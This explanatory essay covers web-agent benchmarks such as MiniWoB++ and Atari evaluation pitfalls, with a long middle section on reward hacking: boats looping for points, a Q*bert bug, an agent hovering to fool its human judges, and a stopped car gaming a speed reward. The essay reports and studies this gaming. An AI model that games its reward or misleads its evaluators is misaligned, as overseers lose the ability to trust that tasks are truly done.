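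That is good evidence that demonstrations mattered, although Humphreys and colleagues could do only one training run for each condition. It doesn't show that Shi and colleagues would have succeeded with the same recordings, because the newer agent had a much larger network and read the DOM as well as the screen. When Humphreys and colleagues removed the DOM, the agent's performance fell by 75%. Removing the pixels lowered it much less, because MiniWoB++ pages represent even drawn shapes as text. In the main experiments, the environment also gave the agent a list of strings it might need to type. Without this list, the agent learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the form.

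The agent trained on all the tasks together also needed less practice on each task than agents trained separately on one task each. It was therefore transferring skills between tasks, as OpenAI had hoped agents would do in Universe. But the tasks used small web pages with similar controls, and the agent practised on every task before the test, so the experiment did not measure how it would handle an unfamiliar task.

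The agent scored zero on two tasks. One was a memory game that flashed buttons too quickly for an agent that looked at the screen about twice a second. In the other, it had to find and delete a file in a Unix terminal, where people type commands instead of clicking icons. Most human participants had never used a terminal, so they had to learn the commands too.

### Language models with a few examples

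A language model has usually read about terminal commands before it attempts a MiniWoB++ task. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) used this kind of knowledge to replace most of the demonstrations. They put two or three examples of each task in the prompt without retraining the model. The model received the page as HTML, the code that describes a web page.

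Their method has the model criticise and improve its own work. In one example, where the model must delete a file ending in ".rb", it writes a plan, looks for problems and revises it. At each step it then proposes an action, adapts it to the page and, if necessary, corrects the format so the software can carry it out. The agent scored slightly higher than a composite of the best earlier result on each task from systems that used both demonstrations and RL. It used about 11,000 times fewer demonstrations than Humphreys and colleagues' agent. That agent scored higher overall with its list of strings, but lower without it.

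*Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the model complete examples of successful attempts, with irrelevant parts of the pages removed. It searched a memory for examples from similar tasks, so it didn't need demonstrations of every task. It succeeded 99.2% of the time on 64 tasks, using examples from 48. Zheng, Wang and colleagues put the success rate of Kim and colleagues' earlier system at 90.6% on 54 tasks.

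Both groups had to leave out some tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the average. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) reports results on 43 tasks that suit language models. It excludes tasks that require vision, such as counting shapes, and tasks such as entering a date, where the text interface didn't offer the necessary actions. It also excludes the terminal task because the model tended to use more advanced commands than the simulated terminal supported, so an agent could fail by knowing commands that the page's designers hadn't allowed for.

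### Is MiniWoB solved?

Scores are lower when researchers test general-purpose agents on the whole collection without examples of the tasks. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), the best of six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 69.8% of 625 attempts using text alone. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), Lù and Reddy gave agents both text and screenshots and tested them on 125 types of task. Gemini 3 Pro completed 74.7%.

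| Source | Tasks or attempts | Demonstrations of the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys and colleagues | 104 tasks | About 23,000 per task | Equal to the human average |
| Kim and colleagues | 54 tasks | 2 or 3 per task | 90.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 64 tasks | Examples from 48 tasks | 99.2% |
| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* | 625 attempts | None | 69.8% |
| Lù and Reddy | 125 tasks | None | 74.7% |

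The later tests in the table covered tasks that the earlier ones had omitted, and the agents had no examples to follow, so the lower scores don't show that agents got worse after 2023. Stronger models have also appeared since. Methods tuned to a suitable selection of MiniWoB++ tasks have scored 99%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On the full collection, however, a general agent could still fail a quarter of these very small tasks in early 2026.

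The collection is still available and has more than 100 environments, and the Farama Foundation hosts its documentation. It is now mainly useful as a quick test of basic skills, while researchers use larger websites to study longer, more realistic tasks.

### Pretraining, data or compute?

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team attributed the change to scale. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a July 2025 interview, the host asked what had made the World of Bits problem solvable. Casey Chu replied that the scale of training must have grown by "like 100,000x or something", but said he didn't know the real multiplier. The Decoder reported this as an increase in compute, but Chu also mentioned the amount of data in pretraining and RL, so the number combines several changes.

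More compute alone could not have made the 2017 method work. In the earlier illustration, 100,000 times the budget would allow 100 billion steps. A random agent would then complete a sequence of five correct clicks about four times, but probably never a sequence of six. The extra compute makes successful sequences only two or three clicks longer. For the Alaska Airlines form, even 100 billion attempts would give less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a single reward. Humphreys and colleagues' experiments also support this, since RL without demonstrations performed much worse than the two combined.

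Compute helped because developers used it to train models on human data, which gave agents a much better starting point than random clicking. Chu said a model must be able to complete basic tasks before RL begins, and that his team had spent two or three years teaching models to reason about a page and understand what they saw. This agrees with Karpathy's diagnosis. Chu's team then let the model experiment with a browser, a terminal and other tools, and rewarded it for completing difficult tasks correctly and efficiently. His colleague Isa Fulford said this stage needed a minuscule amount of data compared with pretraining.

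Liu and colleagues solved many MiniWoB tasks without pretraining by restricting the agent's choices, and Humphreys and colleagues did so by collecting demonstrations on a large scale. Neither group showed an agent that could take on a new kind of task without further training. Pretrained models made this much easier. Kim and colleagues' agent needed only a few examples, and the agents in Lù and Reddy's tests were given none.

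The figure of 11,000 times fewer demonstrations can also be misleading, because it leaves out the huge quantity of human writing that the language model had already learned from. With that text included, the total amount of data did not fall. Developers replaced recordings of people doing particular tasks with text written for other reasons, which was far easier to collect and useful for many more tasks. Some of that text may have described MiniWoB, whose pages had been public for years. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* raises this possibility for other public benchmarks, where a newer version of the same model had improved.

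Not every pretrained model works well. Kim and colleagues' agent beat an earlier language model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 web demonstrations. But in their tests, the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, struggled with the tasks even though it seemed to understand HTML. In Lù and Reddy's tests, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) completed 11.8% of MiniWoB tasks, while a 4-billion-parameter version completed 61.1%. Pretraining became effective for web tasks only when models were capable enough and could apply their knowledge to an instruction.

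Even then, agents remain weak at some physical skills. Fulford said in 2025 that picking a date from a calendar was "just the hardest task" for ChatGPT agent. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on 97 types of interface component, warns that a long workflow can fail because the agent mishandles one date picker or drag target.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason why web agents fail at dragging. It tested ten relatively small open-weight agents, whose parameters anyone can download, on 65 artificial websites. On average, the agents completed only 12.4% of dragging and gesture actions, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. Agents trained specifically for web or computer use were worse at dragging than general models, although they were better at common actions such as typing. The researchers then used a language model to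 label the skills required by 15,700 tasks from four existing web datasets. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, so agents trained on similar tasks would get little practice at it.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 3,100 short examples of individual skills. Its success at single skills rose by 24.9 percentage points on websites it had not seen in training, but the gain did not carry over directly to complete tasks. The researchers had to add a planner that broke each task into short steps the model could carry out. With the planner, success on complete tasks rose by 19.4 points on the unfamiliar sites.

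## How did game agents score highly without playing as intended?

The early web agents failed mainly because they almost never found a reward. Some game agents found plenty of reward, but earned it in ways that had little to do with playing the game well. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### CoastRunners

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, which involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used in its first experiments with Universe. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark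 of RL systems on racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. On average, it scored 20% more than human players.

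Clark and Amodei don't report which algorithm they used, how long they trained the agent, how many training runs they did or how many people supplied the human score. Their post therefore shows that an agent can end up in the lagoon, but not how often this happens. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human players were presumably trying to win the race. Someone told to ignore the race and collect points might have found the lagoon too.

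This agent's benchmark score alone would have made it look like a superhuman racer. Watching it play or checking how often it finished the race would have revealed the problem immediately.

### Loops and bugs in other games

While developing Gym Retro, OpenAI found "numerous examples" of similar behaviour, which it called reward farming. The reward was the increase in the game's score. In *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance*, the agents' characters became trapped in endless loops that scored points quickly.

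OpenAI published video clips of these loops but no scores, so it's unclear whether looping was the best way to score. In CoastRunners, looping scored higher than normal play. In other games, an agent may loop because its learning algorithm got stuck on a mediocre strategy, even though playing on would score higher. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier reports of this in the Atari games *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist*. A better algorithm might avoid getting stuck in those games, but in CoastRunners it would probably find the loop in the lagoon sooner.

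A stranger case came from the Atari game *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube while avoiding enemies. In *Benchmarking Canonical Evolution Strategies for Playing Atari*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with a method that resembles breeding. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, played one game with each and combined the 50 highest scorers into the next network.

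One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't advance to the second level. Instead, the cubes started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before time ran out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) puts the previous state of the art at about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

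The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and it scored low in 22 of them. The average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. That average describes none of the games well, because the agent scored close to a million when it triggered the bug and far less when it didn't. Two other training runs with the same method produced agents that averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

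Warren Davis, who worked on the original Q\*bert arcade game, told BBC News that the agent's behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", though he didn't know the code of the version it had played (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*).

The agents found a second trick in *Q\*bert*. An agent would wait until an enemy was beside it, then jump off the pyramid, and the enemy would follow and die. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points from the kill to gain another, so it could repeat the cycle. Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. If the first account is right, the agent was exploiting the game's ordinary rules.

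Agents can score highly without playing as intended for different reasons, which need different repairs. In *CoastRunners*, as far as anyone has reported, the program worked as its developers intended, but the score was a poor proxy for racing, so OpenAI needed a different reward. The blinking cubes in *Q\*bert* came from a faulty program, so someone would have to fix the game or exclude it from the test. Researchers can also cause the problem by adding a reward to help the agent learn, if that reward changes which behaviour earns the most.

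### Why looping can beat finishing

If the score is a poor proxy for the intended goal, an agent can earn more by looping than by finishing a race. As an invented example, suppose a boat race lasts at most 120 seconds. One agent heads straight for the finish and collects 1,500 points from targets on the way. It finishes after 90 seconds, which ends the episode and earns a 500-point bonus, for a total of 2,000. Another agent circles in a lagoon near the start and earns 300 points from each 10-second loop. It completes 12 loops and scores 3,600.

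More generally, looping for the whole episode beats racing straight to the finish when

*rT/t* > *P* + *B*

where *r* is the reward per loop, *t* the time per loop, *T* the length of the episode, *P* the points collected on the way to the finish and *B* the finishing bonus.

Increasing the bonus only partly fixes this. An agent can use its 30 spare seconds for three loops and then race to the finish, scoring 900 + 1,500 + *B*. This beats continuous looping once the bonus exceeds 1,200 points. But however large the bonus, the agent still scores highest by circling for as long as it can and finishing at the last moment, because finishing earlier gives up the points from the spare loops.

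The designers could make the agent hurry by rewarding each target only once, or by reducing the bonus by more than 30 points every second. OpenAI's later benchmark for the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, described in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), included a bonus that started at 1,000 points and fell steadily to zero over about five minutes.

Discounting can also shrink a distant finishing bonus to almost nothing. Nichol and colleagues' agents chose about 15 actions per second, and one of their algorithms, PPO, used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 90 seconds away is therefore 1,350 steps in the future and is multiplied by 0.99<sup>1350</sup>, or about 0.0000013. At the start of the race, even a finishing bonus of a million points would count for little more than one point, while the 300 points from a loop that ends in 10 seconds would count for about 66. Nichol and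 colleagues noted that discounting might prevent agents from making use of the completion bonus in their own work.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

When rewards are distant, designers often add smaller ones along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when the added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged.

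Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides give an example of how a reward meant to help an agent learn can lead it away from its goal. A bicycle must travel right along a short row of positions to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each move that doesn't reach the goal costs 1 point. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. A move to the right then earns a net 2 points, while a move back still costs 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it has enough time, it scores more by riding back and forth than by reaching the goal.

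This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution gives every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the additional reward

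*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back if it returns. In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so γ is 1, and the potential rises by 3 with each position to the right. Moving right earns 3 extra points and moving left costs 3 extra. A move forward and back therefore costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

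The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *s*<sub>n</sub>, its additional rewards, with the usual discounting, add up to

[γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(*s*<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>1</sub>)] + … = γ<sup>n</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero, the total is −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected total from that starting state changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal or nearly optimal.

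The condition on the end state matters because, if episodes could end in states with different potentials, the additional reward would favour some endings over others.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. Potential-based rewards can speed up learning considerably, especially if the potential closely estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. However, most successful robotics projects have used simpler added rewards that lack the guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023).

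*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, calls the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But OpenAI's first-hand account describes the points as the game's own score and mentions no separate reward for finishing. It's therefore more accurate to say that OpenAI trained the agent on a poor proxy. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the original reward is bad, so adding it to that score would have left the agent circling in the lagoon. OpenAI would have had to replace the score, perhaps with a measure of progress along the course.

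For *Sonic*, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded agents for moving right, towards the end of the level, instead of for the game's score. They took the reward away when agents moved left, so an agent that went round in circles gained nothing. But some levels require the player to go back a long way before continuing, and the reward discouraged this. For training, the researchers therefore rewarded agents only when they got further right than before in that episode. Agents could then turn back without a penalty, but still gained nothing by going in circles.

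Even this reward didn't guarantee normal play. OpenAI found that one agent had learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right. The reward correctly measured the agent's position, but the game let the agent go where it shouldn't have been able to.

### Separating the reward from the result

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test environments where the agent learns from a visible reward function, *R*. The researchers judge it by a hidden performance function, *R*\*, which represents what its designers wanted. They call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if the functions are identical but the task is hard for other reasons, such as a change in the environment after training.

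One environment is a simplified version of CoastRunners. A boat moves around a small track for 100 steps and earns 3 points whenever it enters a tile marked with an arrow in the arrow's direction. The hidden performance function counts laps, but the boat can earn just as many points by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by completing laps.

In another environment, the agent has to water tomato plants and earns a reward for each plant that appears watered. It can also step into a bucket, which makes every plant look watered even as they dry out. This time the agent interferes with the observation that determines its reward.

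Leike and colleagues trained two RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. In both environments, the agents earned high rewards but performed poorly on the hidden measure. They moved back and forth on the track in the boat environment and stayed in the bucket in the other.

The test may seem unfair because nobody told the agents what they were supposed to do. Leike and colleagues accept that an agent can't easily know whether stepping into the bucket is a mistake or an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. They defend the test because designers of real systems will also make mistakes in their rewards, and researchers need agents that can cope with them. They also point out that an agent usually earns more reward during training as it becomes more robust, which gives it an incentive to improve, whereas it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

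Krakovna and colleagues suggest that whether exploiting a loophole counts as success depends on the purpose of the experiment. It is a sign of success if researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given number, but a failure if they want the boat to race. OpenAI's benchmark was supposed to measure performance in racing games, so the CoastRunners score was misleading, however well the algorithm had worked.

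The gridworlds' hidden measures were easy to write because the researchers had designed each world around a known loophole. In a real game or workplace, no one has a complete formula for what they want, but a partial measure can still help. For example, OpenAI could have recorded race completions without rewarding them, and would have noticed the problem when the agent scored highly without finishing a race.

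### Do more capable agents exploit bad rewards more?

A weak agent may never find a loophole. Most of the *Q\*bert* agents missed the bug that produced the million-point games. Pan and colleagues tested whether this holds more generally by training agents of different abilities on nine deliberately faulty rewards and measuring them with what the researchers considered the true reward. The tests used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game *Riverraid*.

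Their main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

One of the sudden drops came from a simulation of cars joining a highway. The true aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the agent's reward depended on average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could keep moving quickly, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

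Testing only the smaller networks could easily mislead an evaluator, because their scores and true performance would both look reasonable, with no sign that a larger network would behave completely differently. Checking that the score and the true reward usually rise together would not be enough either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their cases, including some in which agents exploited the reward.

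Greater ability didn't always make the problem worse. In one version of *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the normal game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, which raised both rewards. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

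The count of five also depends on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, as they were rewarded for doing, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true aim to be a low expected cost for a patient with little money. Many doctors would consider the same result good treatment. Without this case, the true reward fell in four of nine cases, all in the traffic and COVID-19 simulations.

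Network size is also only one measure of ability. In the other *Riverraid* task, longer training reduced the true reward, though larger networks didn't. The agent was supposed to stay alive while moving smoothly, but the reward it was trained on gave too little weight to smoothness. Training improved both rewards at first, but the true reward later began to fall. The experiments suggest that a reward that works for a weak agent may stop working for a stronger one, so researchers need to check it again when the agent improves.

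### How well did OpenAI's remedies work?

Clark and Amodei proposed three ways to reduce the problem, besides designing rewards more carefully: learning from demonstrations, using human feedback, and transferring what agents learn from similar games.

Careful design helps, but closing one loophole often opens another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first rewarded the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced a top-heavy pole that tipped over and swung its foot into the air. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes a similar problem that arose later in a racing game. The developers tried several handwritten penalties for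 causing collisions, and the agent found loopholes in all of them.

An agent trained only to copy people would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, because nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish. But such an agent needs enough good recordings and may do badly in situations they don't cover, as the first web agents did. If its designers then improve it through RL on the game's score, they again give it a reason to loop.

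Human feedback was a more promising fix, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount might have been enough. This is plausible for CoastRunners, because a person can tell from a short video that the boat is going in circles. In the usual method, people judge examples of the agent's behaviour, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the agent trains on those predictions. But the agent can then exploit the reward model's mistakes.

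Agents trained on human judgment did this within a year, in work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Pan and colleagues describe a Pong agent from the same work, whose reward was learned from human judgments instead of taken from the game's score. It hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

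People can correct such mistakes if they keep giving feedback as the agent changes. Pan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of three Atari games in which the researchers stopped updating the reward model. The agents then got high predicted scores but low actual scores. Human feedback works best when people can see whether the agent has succeeded and keep checking throughout training. This method was a better remedy than OpenAI's other two, but it moved part of the problem from the game's score to the reward model and the people who trained it.

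The third proposal was to train an agent on many similar games so that it might infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, such as finishing the race in a racing game. Clark and Amodei recognised that this inference could be wrong. An agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road was also a minor matter where the stakes were high.

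OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest tested how well agents could transfer skills from old *Sonic* levels to new ones. The organisers supplied the reward on the new levels, so agents did not have to work out the goal themselves. OpenAI reported that the winning team scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, using a network trained on earlier levels. The runner-up scored 4,446 with an agent that started from scratch. The contest therefore gives little reason to think that agents of the time could have inferred the purpose of an unfamiliar game.

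Pretrained language models have now learned from text much of the common sense that OpenAI hoped agents would acquire from similar games, including what a race is for. But models trained with RL can still exploit a faulty reward even when they know what its designers intended.

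## What did a high Atari score fail to show?

Even when an Atari agent seemed to play normally, its score could be misleading. The agent might have memorised a sequence of joystick moves and ignored the screen, or had six times as long to collect points as an agent with a lower score. Researchers also tested agents on the same games used for training, so a high score gave little indication of how an agent would do on a level it had never seen.

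### Playing from memory

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) added none, so almost every game was deterministic. Each of these games began in the same state, and the same joystick inputs always led to the same result. An agent that stumbled on a good sequence of moves could repeat it for the same score every time, without looking at the screen.

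Engineers call this open-loop control. A garden sprinkler on a timer is open-loop because it comes on even in the rain, whereas one with a moisture sensor is closed-loop because it responds to what it measures. Most useful tasks need closed-loop control, since an agent can rarely return to exactly the same situation.

Some of ALE's developers wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit the games' determinism. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried, along with their rewards, in a branching tree. Because the same moves always lead to the same result, it needs to try each sequence only once. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the most rewarding sequence so far, then replays it in the next game with an occasional random move. If it dies on move 300, for example, a random change at move 290 may keep it alive, and it then replays the longer sequence. It learns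 nothing about what enemies look like or how to avoid them.

The Brute is an algorithm that can't react to anything on the screen. Machado and colleagues report that, in a 2015 test by Bellemare and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. It did less well in Machado's test, which used different rules and only five games. There it scored about twice as much as the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* but lost in the other three. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points to DQN's 32.2. Still, such an algorithm shouldn't win any of the games in a test of general competence.

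### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, called sticky actions, and built it into a new version of ALE. On every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's choice and repeats the action from the previous frame. If the agent chooses action *a* at time *t*, the action *A*<sub>t</sub> that the emulator carries out is

*A*<sub>t</sub> = *a* with probability 1 − ς, or *A*<sub>t−1</sub> with probability ς

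where ς, the stickiness, is 0.25.

A memorised sequence soon fails under this rule. If the sequence changes action ten times, the probability that all ten changes take effect on time is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6%. With 100 changes, the probability is about one in three trillion.

The delays are short. If the agent keeps requesting a new action, the probability that it takes effect exactly *k* frames late is ς<sup>k</sup>(1 − ς), because the emulator must repeat the old action *k* times and then accept the new one. The action is on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in 19% and two frames late in 5%. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. An agent that watches the screen can see where its character has ended up and choose its next move accordingly, while a memorised sequence continues unchanged.

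Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game test with sticky actions and got these average scores:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

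With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, and about 90% or more in three of them. DQN's largest loss was 11%, in *Asterix*. But sticky actions can do more harm than this to agents that respond to the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for RL experiments, found that they typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN. Rainbow still outscored DQN.

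The DQN team had tried to disrupt memorised sequences by starting each test game with a random number of idle frames, but the game was still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well. Letting the game run while the agent chooses its next action, as Universe did, also disrupts memorised sequences but makes results hard to reproduce.

Sticky actions did not stop scripts from replaying successful action sequences. For their *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, Nichol and colleagues used a milder version, which delayed each action by one frame with probability 0.25. They also wrote a script called JERK that ignores the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it stops making progress, and increasingly replays the sequences with the highest average rewards. JERK scored 1,904 on the test levels, compared with 1,489 for PPO and 2,749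 for Rainbow. Small delays do little harm to this strategy because holding down the right button works almost as well one frame late.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) made memorised sequences the first stage of training in *First return, then explore*. Their system, Go-Explore, saves promising positions in the emulator, returns to them, makes random moves from there and keeps the best sequences it finds. These sequences beat the human baseline in all 55 games they tried, so a "superhuman" score in a deterministic game doesn't require a policy. The researchers then used the sequences as demonstrations to train neural networks on 11 games that had been hard for earlier methods, with sticky actions switched on. These agents also beat the average human score in all 11 games.

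Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57, a rival system, was tested under "mostly deterministic conditions" when it passed the human baseline on every game in the Atari collection at about the same time. Its scores therefore rule out memorised moves less clearly than scores with sticky actions could, though they don't show that Agent57 memorised its moves.

### Why published scores were hard to compare

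Papers that used ALE followed different rules, including for when an episode ended. Bellemare and colleagues' original tests ended an episode when the game was over. The DQN team ended each training episode as soon as the agent lost a life, which gives the agent a clear signal that dying is bad. Later work found that this could also lower an agent's score.

Researchers also measured practice in different ways. The original tests gave every agent the same number of training games, so an agent that learned quickly survived longer in each game and got more practice than slower learners. Other researchers counted frames instead. But most agents choose an action only every fourth or fifth frame (frame skipping), and papers did not report this consistently. An agent that makes 50 million decisions with a frame skip of four has played for 200 million frames, or about 38 days at normal speed. A reader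 who mistook decisions for frames would think it had practised for less than ten days.

Tuning mattered too. Bellemare and colleagues chose settings on only five games, but some later researchers used the whole collection, and a few tuned their methods separately for each game.

Researchers could summarise the same training run in different ways. Some reported the average score after training, while the DQN team tested the agent at intervals during training and reported the version that did best. Reporting the best version hides sudden collapses, such as one that Machado and colleagues found in *Centipede*, where a simpler learning method reached a high score early and then lost it. It can also exaggerate an agent's ability. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 1,000 points throughout training and each of 50 tests has a random error with a standard deviation of 100. The best result will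 be about 1,225 on average, although the agent never improved. Retesting the chosen version removes this bias.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) identified the time limit as another difference that Machado and colleagues had left out. Machado and colleagues stopped each game after five minutes, while most recent work allowed 30. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is about six times higher under the longer limit. If several agents all survive to the limit, small differences between their scores are weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

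Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much the rules mattered by retraining Rainbow with sticky actions, no signal for lost lives and all 18 joystick inputs, including those that have no effect in a given game. On a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the human world record, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That 1.6-point drop was nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules. A researcher who compared a new algorithm with an old published score could therefore mistake a change in the rules for a major advance.

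This estimate is rough because Toromanoff and colleagues trained only one agent per game for most games. Training on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, so the full set of 61 games would take more than a year. The long training time is also why researchers so often copied old scores into their tables instead of rerunning the older algorithms.

### Faults in the emulator

Toromanoff and colleagues also found faults that made some scores meaningless. In *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *Defender*, the score returned to zero when it reached one million, and the emulator gave the agent a reward of −1,000,000. An agent that earned 5.2 million points would have a reported score of 200,000, so a weaker agent that died at 900,000 would appear more than four times as good. Published *Asterix* scores for Rainbow and another algorithm show the same pattern, climbing to a million and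 then varying at random.

Other games could go on forever. When the researchers removed the time limit, *BattleZone* consistently reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game, and *Yar's Revenge* sometimes did the same. A single occurrence could ruin a training run. The researchers found these faults by chance and thought other games might contain more, in addition to the *Q\*bert* bug that other agents had exploited.

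They solved this by dropping the ordinary time limit and ending a game only after five minutes without a reward. They also recommended ignoring any reward below −1,000, since no game they tested legitimately gave one. These rules are easy to apply, but someone first had to notice that the numbers were wrong, which happened seven years after ALE went online.

### Better than which human?

A high Atari score did not show that an agent could match the best human players. Researchers often called agents "human-level" or "superhuman", but they usually meant that an agent had outscored the human players in the DQN team's tests. On a scale where random play is 0% and those players' performance is 100%, Rainbow's median score was about 200%. Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records for 58 games on the same scale, and the median record was 4,400%.

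They also improved Rainbow and compared the new agent directly with the world records. In half of the games, its score was no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record. It beat the record in four games with no time limit and in none with a five-minute limit. The comparison is harsh because a record is one person's best game, often after hours of play, while the agent's score is an average over 100 games. Still, the results show that calling an agent "superhuman" meant little without describing the human it was compared with.

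Some agents performed poorly because of how researchers had processed the rewards. To use the same settings in every game, researchers often replaced each reward with −1, 0 or +1. In *Bowling*, the large reward for a series of strikes then counted no more than the reward for knocking down one pin, so the agent learned to avoid strikes. Agents also lacked knowledge that people bring to a game. In *Riverraid*, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the plane fly longer. The agents didn't treat fuel as useful and soon ran out.

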